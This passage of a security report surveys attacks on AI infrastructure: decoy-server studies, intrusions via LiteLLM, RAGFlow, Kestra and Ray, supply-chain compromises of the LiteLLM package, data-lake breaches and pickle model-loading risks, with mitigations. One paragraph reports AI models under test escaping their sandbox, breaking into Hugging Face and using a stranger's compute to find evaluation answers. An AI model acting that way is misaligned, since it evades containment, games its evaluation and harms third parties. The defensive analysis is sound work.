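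These attackers knew the software well. LiteLLM's administrator key was not in a file on the decoy, so they read it from the running program's memory. They also queried gateways to identify the model behind them, which Wiz suggests helped them decide whether to steal the provider key, use the model through the gateway or move on. One attacker hid a mining program in a folder with a name like those used by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, where an administrator might overlook it.

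Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers more often wanted to put the models to work. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, set up decoy gateways, model servers and agents on several clouds and recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts. Several attackers sent their own AI work through the decoys. One group, which had used up its paid credit elsewhere, was running a system of five AI agents and used the decoy as a backup for its usual providers. Another attacker connected a hacking agent to a decoy and aimed it at a French online shop. A real company whose server was used this way could have paid for an attack on somebody else and appeared to be its source.

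Attackers also tried to steal keys from Zenity's decoys. In almost 3,000 attempts from more than 20 addresses, they used a server-side request forgery flaw in LiteLLM to try to make the gateway send its administrator and provider keys to their servers. Attackers began exploiting a separate LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure on 10 April 2026, and Zenity recorded nearly 600 more requests of that kind over six weeks.

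The security company Sekoia reported in October 2026 that one attacker stole credentials from a decoy server running Flowise and tried to turn the server's AI agent into an assistant for attacking other systems.

These aims are hard to rank because credentials are a means to the others. A thief can use a provider key to run models at the victim's expense, sell the key, or do both. Mining differs because the attacker needs the machine itself. The mining on Wiz's decoys fits CrowdSec's view that most attackers of MLflow want the machines. But a thief who collects cloud credentials in three minutes and leaves may plan any of these uses, or may want the company's data.

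### Attempts to alter models

Attackers rarely tried to alter models. Vectoral's decoys recorded attempts from 342 addresses to use the functions for managing models and servers. According to Lenhard, some attackers tried to replace the model the server offered users. If they had succeeded on a real server, they could have changed the instructions the model gave to other software and so attacked its users' machines.

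Elzer and her colleagues' decoys recorded 29 attempts to create a model under the name of an existing official one. In 27 requests, attackers tried to add a message claiming that the system had a flaw and asking for a Bitcoin donation. Others put code for mining cryptocurrency into a model's configuration.

This is evidence of attempted model tampering outside red-team exercises, but the attempts were crude. The first user to see a message demanding Bitcoin would know something was wrong. None of these attackers is known to have tried a subtler change, such as making a fraud model approve certain claims, but the decoys had no fraud model to change.

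A login on the Ollama server would have blocked these visitors. Ollama does not require one by default, so anyone who can reach the server can usually use, add and delete its models.

### Whether anyone wanted the models or the data

None of the studies by Wiz, Zenity, Vectoral, Elzer and her colleagues, or Hammouchi and Lenzini reports the theft of a model or training dataset. CipherWatch's account of Sysdig's decoys doesn't mention any such theft either.

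The Ollama study has the most direct evidence on model theft. A thief could copy a model using Ollama's function for uploading models to another server. In 84 days, the four decoys received only 24 requests to use this function, from 12 addresses. The requests all contained file paths or outside web addresses, not the names of models the decoys offered. Elzer and her colleagues interpret the paths as attempts to find files on the server.

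But the decoys offered Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, which anyone can download for free, so a thief had no reason to steal them. The result is weak evidence of what the same visitors would do with an insurer's fraud model, which exists nowhere else.

The other decoys had similar limits. Hammouchi and Lenzini state that theirs held no real model, key or datastore. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* defines a decoy as a system without sensitive data and describes the difficulty of making one convincing without letting attackers use it to harm others. An attacker who found no data to copy would look the same in the records as one who did not want any.

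Elzer and her colleagues built two of their decoys to remember each visitor's actions and update the list of models, while the other two always gave fixed answers. The two kinds attracted about the same number of addresses, but the more realistic pair received 95% of the requests to download new models. This suggests that attackers do more when a server seems to react to their actions, although a few persistent visitors could account for the difference. A decoy with a believable data lake might therefore record behaviour that these did not.

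Canary credentials have the same weakness at a later stage of the attack. hrbrmstr's keys were denied access to anything useful, so the study could not show whether a thief who reached Bedrock would also have searched the company's storage. It does show what the thief tried first, and an attacker mainly interested in data would probably have begun by listing storage locations.

Careful attackers may also avoid decoys. Many visitors to Vectoral's decoys asked a riddle about sheep, changing the numbers each time, which would expose a server that gave prepared answers. Hammouchi and Lenzini accept that an attacker who tests their decoy's reasoning will recognise it as fake. An attacker who wants a particular company's model would more likely steal an employee's login, and no public decoy would record that theft.

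At least one attacker has broken into an AI tool to get to a company's data systems. In that operation, described by Sysdig, the tool was a Langflow server and the target was a separate production database. Someone watching only the Langflow server could have mistaken the attack for an ordinary search for credentials.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting canaries in services that hold real data. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos put canaries in two million prompts and sent them to AI providers. The canaries revealed breaches at three providers. According to *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (KBY Technologies, 2026), attackers used the fake secrets from the prompts, in some cases even though Dragos had requested a setting under which the provider should not keep the prompts.

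The study is good evidence that attackers take data from working AI services, though the data came from prompts, not training datasets. It could detect a theft only when somebody tried to use the stolen secrets. A thief who copied the insurer's claims documents would not be detected this way unless the documents also contained canaries and the thief tried to use them.

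## Case reports of intrusions into AI platforms

Investigators of break-ins at real companies can sometimes follow an intruder further than a decoy server allows. Gund and Maniath (2026) reconstruct three intrusions at unnamed companies, all investigated by Microsoft, in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*. The targets were a LiteLLM gateway, the document-retrieval system RAGFlow and the workflow engine Kestra, all reachable from the internet.

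### From a gateway to its database

The LiteLLM gateway passed requests from the company's applications to outside model providers. Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder got in by attacking this gateway. It is less certain which flaws the intruder used, but its observations were consistent with a combination of two. CVE-2026-42271 lets a logged-in user run commands through LiteLLM's test for connections to outside tools, which attackers also abused on decoy systems. CVE-2026-48710, in the Starlette web framework that LiteLLM uses, can let an outsider bypass the login.

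Attackers don't always need a flaw in the gateway. Rankiteo's *LiteLLM* describes a June 2026 case in which, according to the security company Darktrace, an attacker guessed their way into a cloud machine running LiteLLM and used it to mine cryptocurrency.

In Microsoft's case, the intruder's first program read the gateway's environment variables and picked out anything that looked like a secret. It collected the gateway's database connection string, which contains the database's address and login details, and searched for provider keys and the gateway's administrator key. The program had three ways to send out the results, in case the company's network blocked one.

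A later program used the connection string to log in to the database, a separate service on Azure, and copied records from two tables. The first describes the models the gateway offers and can include the providers' keys. The second holds virtual keys, which the gateway issues to the company's own teams and applications so that they don't need the providers' keys. If the company had replaced only its provider keys after the attack, the intruder would still have had working virtual keys.

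This is an unusually clear record of an intruder moving from an AI platform to data stored elsewhere. The database accepted anyone who presented the connection string, and the gateway kept that string where the intruder's program could read it, so the intruder did not need a flaw in the database. IBM's testers relied on the same weakness when they found an MLflow password in a notebook.

The intruder reached the gateway's records, not a data lake. At the insurer, the same attack would have exposed the key for the language model that summarises claimants' letters, but not the claims documents or the fraud model. The loss would have been larger if the insurer had kept other applications' tables in the same database and made them all accessible with one login.

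Keeping the gateway's management functions off the internet would probably have prevented the break-in. Microsoft advises blocking outgoing traffic except to the services the gateway needs, which might have kept the stolen records from leaving. It also recommends putting the database on a private network and limiting the gateway's login to the tables it needs. These two measures would have kept the intruder from using the string elsewhere or opening other tables, but they would not have prevented this theft. The program appears to have run on the gateway's machine, from which the database has to accept connections, and the gateway needs both tables to work.

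The intruder also prepared the machine for cryptocurrency mining and removed other attackers' mining programs. To keep access, they added their own login key to an account on the machine, scheduled programs to restart, and gave those programs names that resembled ordinary system services. They also made some files harder to delete. Installing the LiteLLM patch would not have undone any of these changes.

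### Key theft through RAGFlow and Kestra

RAGFlow prepares a company's documents so that a language model can search them, and its users enter the keys for their model providers into it. Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder attacked the exposed application, but low confidence about which flaw, if any, let them run code. RAGFlow had several publicly known flaws that could have allowed this, and the machine's records were not enough to distinguish between them.

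The intruder first made the server fetch a web address they had supplied, a common way to test for server-side request forgery, and then ran code on the server several days later. A company that noticed the odd request would have had time to take the server offline.

The intruder then altered RAGFlow so that it loaded a hidden program at start-up. The program copied each provider key as somebody entered it, along with the model's name, and suppressed its own errors so that RAGFlow kept working. If the company had suspected a leak and entered a new key without first rebuilding RAGFlow from a clean copy, the intruder would have obtained that key too. The intruder also left a login key inside the container, though a rebuild might remove that as well.

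Microsoft does not report that this intruder copied any documents. It also found no mining on RAGFlow, although it describes making money from computing power as a shared aim of the three intrusions.

Kestra runs automated tasks across a company's other systems, such as copying tables from one data store to another every night. Microsoft says in its detailed account that it has high confidence the intruder used CVE-2026-49869, a flaw that lets an outsider bypass Kestra's login. In its summary of the case, Microsoft is more cautious and describes the flaw as relevant background. Once past the login, the intruder could define a workflow containing their own instructions, and Kestra ran it like any other.

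Kestra had access to the control channel of Docker, the software that ran the machine's containers, so the intruder could read the settings of every other running container. Companies often keep cloud keys and database passwords in these settings. Without that access, the intruder could have reached only the secrets available to Kestra.

The intruder then installed a mining program that kept running after their session ended, and made files harder to delete. A later workflow collected more data and saved it in Kestra's own storage, which left fewer traces than creating new files. Microsoft does not report that this intruder added a login key, so the intruder may have had less reliable access to the machine than the other two intruders.

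eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported on 4 September that CISA had added flaws in LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette to the KEV catalogue. This supports Microsoft's account, but CISA may have relied partly on Microsoft, which had published its findings nine days earlier.

### The ShadowRay campaigns

Attackers have also run two much larger campaigns against Ray, a system for distributing computing work across a group of machines, called a cluster. Users submit jobs through the cluster's dashboard, and a job can be any program. Until November 2025, open-source Ray had no built-in login, so anyone who could reach the dashboard could run code on the cluster.

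Oligo Security described the first campaign, which it named ShadowRay, in March 2024. The earliest attack it found was on 5 September 2023, almost three months before the missing login received a CVE number. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targeted sectors.

Oligo reports thousands of compromised servers in one passage and hundreds of compromised clusters in another. Both could be right, because one cluster contains many machines. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reports that only 315 affected hosts were visible worldwide on 28 March. An internet scan may detect just one machine per cluster, and some owners had probably reacted to Oligo's warning by then. The Censys figure is broadly consistent with hundreds of clusters, but not with Oligo's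 statement that thousands of companies were exposed.

The compromised machines held credentials for production databases, cloud accounts, OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some also held Hugging Face tokens with permission to replace existing models, so an attacker could have tampered with a model that other companies download.

Oligo found evidence that the attackers mined cryptocurrency, opened remote sessions and copied scrambled passwords. One attacker ranked 148th among 3,216 miners in a shared mining pool. Oligo notes that attackers could also have stolen models or interfered with training, but it documents no case of either.

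Oligo estimated that the machines were worth almost a billion dollars. It based this figure on rental prices, which reached $858,480 a year for one machine, so the total does not measure what the victims lost or the attackers earned.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers, which Oligo discovered in early November 2025 but which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every machine in a cluster. They usually took about 60% of the processing power, to avoid attention, and hid their use of the graphics processors from Ray's dashboard. They then used the compromised clusters to search the internet for more clusters to attack. One victim had more than a thousand machines, which would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

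Removing the attackers' software from the internet achieved little. Infected machines checked a GitLab page for new instructions every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the page on 5 November, and the attackers had moved to GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours.

The second campaign involved models and data more directly. The attackers stole credentials that gave full control of a production database. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found the weights of companies' own models on some machines. One server had a shared drive with a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets, apparently several years of a company's work. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the archive would expand to petabytes, which is hard to believe because it would require a compression ratio of more than 4,000 to 1.

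Oligo does not report that anyone copied the archive or the weights. But much of its evidence comes from the job history on Ray's dashboards, which probably does not record what an attacker did in a remote session. One session stayed open for 22 hours, and an attacker could have copied the archive in that time without leaving anything for Oligo to find.

### The dispute over Ray's missing login

Researchers reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, fixed four of them and disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which attackers exploited in both campaigns. According to Oligo, Anyscale considered Ray's lack of a login an expected part of the design. Ray is designed to run code that users submit, and its documentation included instructions to keep it on a controlled network. Anyscale planned to add a login eventually, but thought doing so would be complicated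 and might break existing installations.

Oligo replied that users were exposing Ray anyway, partly because of Ray's own instructions. The official guide to running Ray on Kubernetes encouraged users to let the dashboard accept connections from any network. Industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the flaw. Many scanning tools skip disputed CVEs, so a company could have scanned its systems and received no warning. There was also no fixed version to install.

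As Anyscale said, a closed network would have stopped both campaigns, because the attackers came in from the internet. But it would not have protected against someone already inside the network, such as an intruder using an employee's laptop. Even if the insurer's training cluster had been hidden from the internet, it could still have run any program this intruder submitted. A developer that relies on users for all protection is also partly responsible for guides that lead them to remove it.

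In March 2024, Anyscale responded to Oligo's findings by releasing a tool for checking whether a cluster was exposed. It noted that the clusters it hosted for customers already required authentication. Open-source Ray gained token authentication 20 months later. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) acknowledged on Anyscale's behalf that relying on the network for security was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments".

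Saglam called the new login "opt-out", but users had to turn it on. Ray's *Token Authentication* listed "disabled" as the default. The default has since changed in stages:

| Ray version | Login |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | None |
| 2.52.0 | Available, but off by default |
| 2.59 | On by default for clusters that a program starts on the user's own machine |
| 2.61 | On by default for every cluster |

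The open default in Ray 2.52.0 briefly had its own CVE. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that the CVE programme withdrew it because the default was not a valid vulnerability under Ray's security model and the entry conflicted with an older one, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023). The older entry remains labelled as disputed, so scanning tools may still skip it.

Ray 2.61 will not start a cluster without a token unless the administrator turns the check off. This would have stopped the attackers in both campaigns, who submitted jobs without credentials. However, Ray's guide to the latest release still describes 2.61 as an upcoming version, and existing clusters stay open until their owners upgrade or turn on token authentication themselves.

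The token is also a fairly weak credential because everyone who uses a cluster shares it, it never expires, and Ray stores it in plain text by default. An intruder who copied it from a data scientist's workstation could submit jobs as the attackers in the first campaign did. Ray does not limit what each developer can do on a cluster or isolate one job from another, and its maintainers still tell companies to keep clusters on a controlled network.

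### Intrusions at Hugging Face and Fireworks

In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face's systems by uploading a dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset exploited two weaknesses in its processing service to run code on one of its machines. One weakness was a loader that ran code supplied with a dataset. Hugging Face's library for users already required permission before running such code, but the company's own service could still run it.

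From that machine, the intruder collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services, but it found no evidence of tampering with public models. The processing service had to accept files from strangers, so it needed to treat them as hostile. Running each dataset in isolation, on a machine without useful credentials, could have confined the attack.

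The intruder turned out to be a group of AI models that OpenAI was testing. They had escaped from a closed test environment and were searching for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. This is a rare case in which datasets were clearly the target. It is poor evidence of what criminals want, although criminals could have used the same route.

OpenAI's models also used computing power that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Fortune (2026) reports that the customer had published a service that let anyone run code, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. Requiring a login would have kept the models out.

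Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches. In the first, which the company discovered on 6 October 2026, criminals used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the second began on 23 October, when attackers got into an outside cloud provider. The next day, they reached Fireworks' development machines through it and ran their own program there, which gave them access to datasets and other customer data.

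Customers had also given Fireworks access to their own systems. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, reports that Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. The intruder entered it with Fireworks' valid credentials and read driver's licence data without triggering Uber's alerts. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* reports that at least 7,870 people across three US states were affected.

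Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agents' work. According to David, those records contained credentials that nobody had removed, and the theft led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's copy of an extension marketplace. Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that Notion, which makes workplace software, lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces.

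Uber and Cursor could have reduced their losses without knowing anything about Fireworks' security. David recommends restricting a supplier's keys to expected networks and giving the supplier as little data as possible. A key that worked only from Fireworks' addresses would have been useless to a thief elsewhere, although a thief working from Fireworks' machines could still have used it.

### The search for a stolen model

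The Fireworks case is also the closest to a confirmed model theft. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company said the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists model weights among the affected data.

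"Affected" could mean that the intruder copied the models or only that they could have. "Incomplete" might describe models still in training or files with parts missing. This wording does not confirm that a working model was stolen. Fireworks linked the attack to a group that steals access to language models to use or sell it, so the customers' own models may not have been the target.

A single general news search for stolen model weights, covering reports up to December 2026, found no company that had confirmed the theft of a finished model from its platform. The search did not look separately at earlier years, so older cases may exist.

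Even a thorough search could miss model thefts, because they are harder to notice than most of the attacks in these reports. Cryptocurrency mining slows a company's machines. Stolen access to language models runs up charges, and Greig cites cases from Mandiant in which these exceeded $100,000 in a day. When an attacker copies a model, the original stays in the artefact store and works as before, and the copying adds almost nothing to the company's computing bill.

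Companies also have less reason to report a stolen model than stolen personal information. Uber's losses became public through notices to state authorities, which US breach laws generally require when somebody steals personal information. If an intruder took the insurer's fraud model and no customer data, the insurer might not have to tell anyone.

Investigators choose which of the remaining cases to publish. Microsoft and Oligo have the same commercial reason as the cloud researchers to prefer publishing a long attack over a quiet download by someone with a valid login. Microsoft does not say how many intrusions it investigated before selecting these three, so readers can't tell from these cases how often an intruder who reaches a gateway goes on to its database.

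Investigators can stop too early once they find the visible part of an attack. For example, a company that finds a cryptocurrency mining program on its training machine may delete it, patch the software and close the case without checking whether the intruder also read the artefact store.

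## Breaches of data lakes and training data

Most of the intruders described so far seem to have wanted keys or computing power, and many never reached a large store of data. Other breaches exposed far more data. In most of them, we can tell which credential gave access to the data and whether the attacker had to go through an MLOps platform to get it.

### The link that opened 38 terabytes

Microsoft's AI researchers ran a public GitHub repository with a link for downloading image recognition models from Azure storage. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link gave access to the whole storage account, including 38 TB of private files.

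The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed string that grants access to Azure storage. Whoever creates a token chooses when it expires, what its holder can do, and whether it covers one file, a container of files or an entire account. The researchers' token gave full control of the entire account, so anyone with the link could read, overwrite or delete its files.

Because the models were in pickle format, an attacker could have replaced them with files that ran code on the computer of anyone who followed the instructions in Microsoft's repository. Wiz does not report that any attacker did this. Microsoft (2023) does not mention the write permission or say whether it checked the models for changes.

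The private files included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. The Stack reports that Wiz examined only a small part of the data and found credentials for Azure, Docker and Slack, and keys to Azure storage accounts. Microsoft says that the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk. That could be right if the credentials had expired, but Microsoft does not explain its conclusion.

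The researchers first published the link on 20 July 2020. It expired on 5 October 2021, and the next day they replaced it with one valid until 2051, presumably because downloads had stopped working. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023 and Microsoft revoked the token two days later, so the account had been open for almost three years.

An administrator looking for public storage would have missed it, because Azure still showed the account as private. Azure also keeps no record when somebody creates a token of this type. Microsoft's scanner detected the link in the repository, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive.

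The exposure is confirmed, but neither Wiz nor Microsoft says whether anyone else used the link to read the private files. Azure logs the use of these tokens only if the customer turns on logging for each storage account, so a company in this position may be unable to find out.

A read-only token for one folder would have protected both the private files and the models. Microsoft also recommends that links last an hour or less, which works for a program that can request new links but not for a public download page. Wiz's advice to keep files for sharing in a separate storage account fits this case better. That would have protected the private files even if the token granted too much access, although a stranger with full control could still have replaced the models.

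### Old passwords for Snowflake

Snowflake runs a cloud platform where companies store and query large tables. In April 2024, criminals began logging in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords and copying their data. They did not go through a machine learning system to reach it.

The passwords came from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from an infected computer, so the attackers did not need to break into Snowflake itself. Mandiant investigated the thefts and traced them to infected machines that did not belong to Snowflake, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*.

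At least one password still worked about three and a half years after its theft, since Mandiant dated the earliest relevant infection to November 2020, according to The Stack. TechTarget reports that Mandiant blamed exposed credentials for the break-ins at every customer that hired it to respond. Across the whole campaign, at least 79.7% of the accounts the attackers used had a known earlier exposure. The passwords for the rest may have been stolen in the same way without anyone finding the evidence.

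The Snowflake data thefts are usually said to have had about 165 victims, but iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments* describes these as organisations that may have been exposed. In Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree*, Mandiant's chief technology officer says the attackers entered the accounts of more than 100 customers, which is the safer figure for actual intrusions. Santander and Ticketmaster were among the victims.

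The attackers offered the data for sale and tried to extort the companies. The Cloud Security Alliance estimates that they made more than $2 million, a figure that does not measure the harm to the companies or to the people whose records were in the tables.

The affected accounts had no multi-factor authentication and did not restrict logins to known networks. Either measure would have stopped someone who had only a password. Unlike the employee IBM's testers deceived, an infostealer's victim takes no part in the later login and so cannot complete the second authentication step for the thief. The network restriction is more practical for unattended programs.

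Changing passwords even once a year would also have disabled the oldest ones. The permissions each customer had given the account determined how much a thief could read after logging in.

Snowflake had let customers decide whether to use multi-factor authentication, in line with the usual division of responsibility in the cloud. After the thefts, the company said it was developing a plan to require multi-factor authentication, according to CyberScoop.

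### A security scanner and the LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is available as both a gateway and a Python package. The intruder in Microsoft's case report attacked a running gateway. In March 2026, attackers instead altered the package before companies installed it.

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an Aqua Security tool that developers use to scan their software for security problems. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) identifies them as a group called TeamPCP, which had compromised Trivy first. LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes each new version, installed the compromised scanner automatically.

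In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain on LiteLLM's behalf that all the build steps shared one environment, where the credentials for publishing releases were stored as fixed secrets. The scanner did not need those credentials but could read them. The attackers took them and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which Python users install packages.

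According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and any secrets in the environment variables, and sent them to the attackers. If the insurer's training machine had installed the newest LiteLLM at the start of each job, the attackers would have received the credentials of a machine that reads the data lake, even without knowing that the insurer existed.

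LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before anyone reported a problem. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI runs the site and timed each step. LiteLLM itself warned everyone who had installed the package within a window of more than five hours.

In that time, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute. Comparing the two rates, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations take the newest version.

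It is much harder to say how many companies lost anything. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines, but SC Media says these figures are a reconstruction of who was exposed and need independent verification.

PyPI recommends two precautions, and either would have kept these versions out. A company can record the exact version and fingerprint of every package it uses and install only those. It can also wait until a new version is, for example, three days old before installing it, since somebody will often have noticed any malware by then. The delay would also hold back security fixes, so the company needs an exception for them.

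### What Mercor confirmed and what attackers claimed

Mercor recruits specialists to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) reports that Mercor was the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that the campaign had harmed it.

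Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected specialists on 25 June, confirms that the malware in LiteLLM let an intruder into some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March and that the intruder downloaded personal information. In a public statement the same day, Mercor (2026) said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million specialists had sensitive information affected. It did not say how many, but even 1% of its specialists would be almost 50,000 people. Mercor also said that the breach affected no employee data and very little customer information.

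Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have about 4 TB of Mercor's data. *Mercor Data Breach*, the law firm Hausfeld's summary of a complaint against the company, divides this into roughly 3 TB of interview videos and identity documents, 939 GB of source code and internal data, and 211 GB of candidates' records, including Social Security numbers. The complaint takes these figures from public reporting and does not independently confirm them. Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately respond when The Record asked about Lapsus$'s claims.

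Nolan also covers unconfirmed reports that the theft included customers' datasets and project details, which would matter a great deal to the AI companies. Mercor says many customers work on their own platforms rather than Mercor's, which would have kept their data out of the attackers' reach. The company has an obvious interest in saying this, but working on one's own platform is sensible for anyone who uses a data supplier.

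Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach. Mercor said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it. These claims conflict unless Mercor no longer counts Meta as a frontier lab.

Mercor has not disclosed which credential gave access to the data or how broad its permissions were. The intruder probably used a stolen cloud credential with broad permissions, because the malware collected credentials and Mercor later began replacing its keys regularly and tightened its cloud policies. Installing only a pinned version of LiteLLM would have prevented the break-in. If the machine that ran the malware had held credentials for only one project, the intruder could have downloaded less. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, but according to the dates it gave, the intruder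 had access for up to a week.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

In October 2026, an attacker altered LiteLLM again by a different route. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how a LiteLLM employee published a configuration file on 27 May containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

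The attacker used the key on 10 October. The tool held a GitHub token so that the agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. GitHub treated it as already verified and did not ask for a second factor, even for sensitive changes. A token that could only propose changes to one repository would have worked equally well for the agents and been far less useful to an attacker.

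The attacker used the owner's token to steal tokens from two engineers, change the release system's settings and publish a malicious version on 21 October. LiteLLM normally requires approval from an account tied to a device in its office. It had relaxed this rule that week to release fixes faster, so the attacker could start the release as one employee and approve it as another. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

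LiteLLM's repairs after the March attack did little against the October one. They included putting the publishing credentials out of reach, but in October the attacker made the release system publish the attacker's version. Companies that used LiteLLM's official container image had escaped the March attack because the image installed pinned versions of its components. In October, the attacker's version went into the images too.

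PyPI froze the release after 1 hour and 43 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads and saw the attacker testing stolen AWS credentials within four and a half hours of the upload. The tests checked which AI models the accounts could use, so the attacker's first interest seems to have been free use of models. The attack put many companies' data within reach, but by 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Waiting three days before installing new versions would have kept out this release and those in March.

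### Two direct routes and one through AI software

The three cases with a confirmed exposure or theft of data compare as follows.

| Case | What opened the data | How much it could reach | How long it worked | Confirmed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's storage link | A token in a public link | A whole storage account, with write access | Almost three years | None, although Wiz could read private files |
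| Snowflake customers | Passwords without a second factor | Whatever each user could read | Up to about three and a half years after the password's theft | Records from many companies |
| Mercor | Not disclosed, probably a stolen cloud credential | Not disclosed | Up to a week | Personal information of some specialists |

Of the three breaches, only Mercor's began with AI software. In the other two, anyone with a link or password could get the data directly from the store. Microsoft's link came from a machine learning team, but using it did not require access to a training machine, tracking server or notebook.

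Even the Mercor breach has a fairly loose connection to machine learning. PyPI reports that the attackers also put credential-stealing malware into Telnyx, a package for adding calls and text messages to software. Mercor could presumably have lost the same data through any widely used package on the same machine. AI software may still be an unusually good place for such malware, because gateways and training machines hold many keys.

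The attackers at Hugging Face and Fireworks reached datasets through machine learning platforms. Including these intrusions makes the count three out of five. But the Snowflake thefts count as one case and involved more than 100 companies, so attackers took the direct route at far more organisations than the count suggests. Five well-known cases can't establish how common each route is, especially since training set thefts are less likely to become public than thefts of personal information.

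The best place for a defender to start is with the data store and the credentials that open it. Measures aimed only at the MLOps platform would not have protected Snowflake's customers. Narrowing what each credential can read limits the loss whether an attacker logs in to the store directly or comes through a notebook, because the notebook also needs credentials to read the store.

The insurer could list everything that can open its 10 TB lake, including staff logins, storage keys, shared links and service identities, then narrow the broadest access first. The notebook's identity would be among the broadest, as would any role left over from SageMaker's old quick set-up. Multi-factor authentication on staff logins would block the route that the Snowflake attackers used but wouldn't change the notebook's access. Restricting the lake to the company's network would stop outsiders from using a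 leaked link.

Such a list will have gaps because Azure cannot show which SAS tokens employees have created. To find the programs that use these tokens, the insurer would have to replace the storage account's key, which cancels every token signed with it, and see which programs stop working. The list would also omit any copies of the data that suppliers hold.

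## Controlled experiments on tampered models and poisoned data

None of the intruders that Microsoft, Oligo Security and Hugging Face investigated is known to have altered a company's models or training data. The best evidence on such tampering comes from experiments in which researchers alter files or records and measure the effects.

### Why loading a model can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. Most are harmless, such as creating a list or putting a number in it. But some objects are complicated to rebuild, so the format also has instructions to fetch a named function from the software on the machine and call it. A genuine model may need these to restore its layers. An attacker can instead name a function that runs system commands, and Python will call it while loading the file, before anyone uses the model to make a prediction. IBM's testers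 used this technique when they replaced model files.

Safetensors avoids the problem by leaving out the instructions. The file holds arrays of weights with their names and shapes, and the loading program copies the numbers into memory. That program must already have the code for the model's structure.

The insurer's fraud model would probably be a set of decision trees, which work well on data in tables. XGBoost, a popular program for building them, can save a model as JSON, a plain text format. The file does not need to contain code because all XGBoost models share the same basic structure. But Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) that XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle for teams that need to keep the training settings with the model.

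A safe file format that stores only numbers does not ensure that the numbers are right. An intruder could still replace the fraud model with one that scores certain claims as honest, because this attack does not require any code to run.

Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle models in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two studies identified pickle files differently, but the gap suggests that developers are choosing other formats for new models while old pickle files stay in use. Neither figure covers companies' private artefact stores.

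### Flaws in settings described as safe

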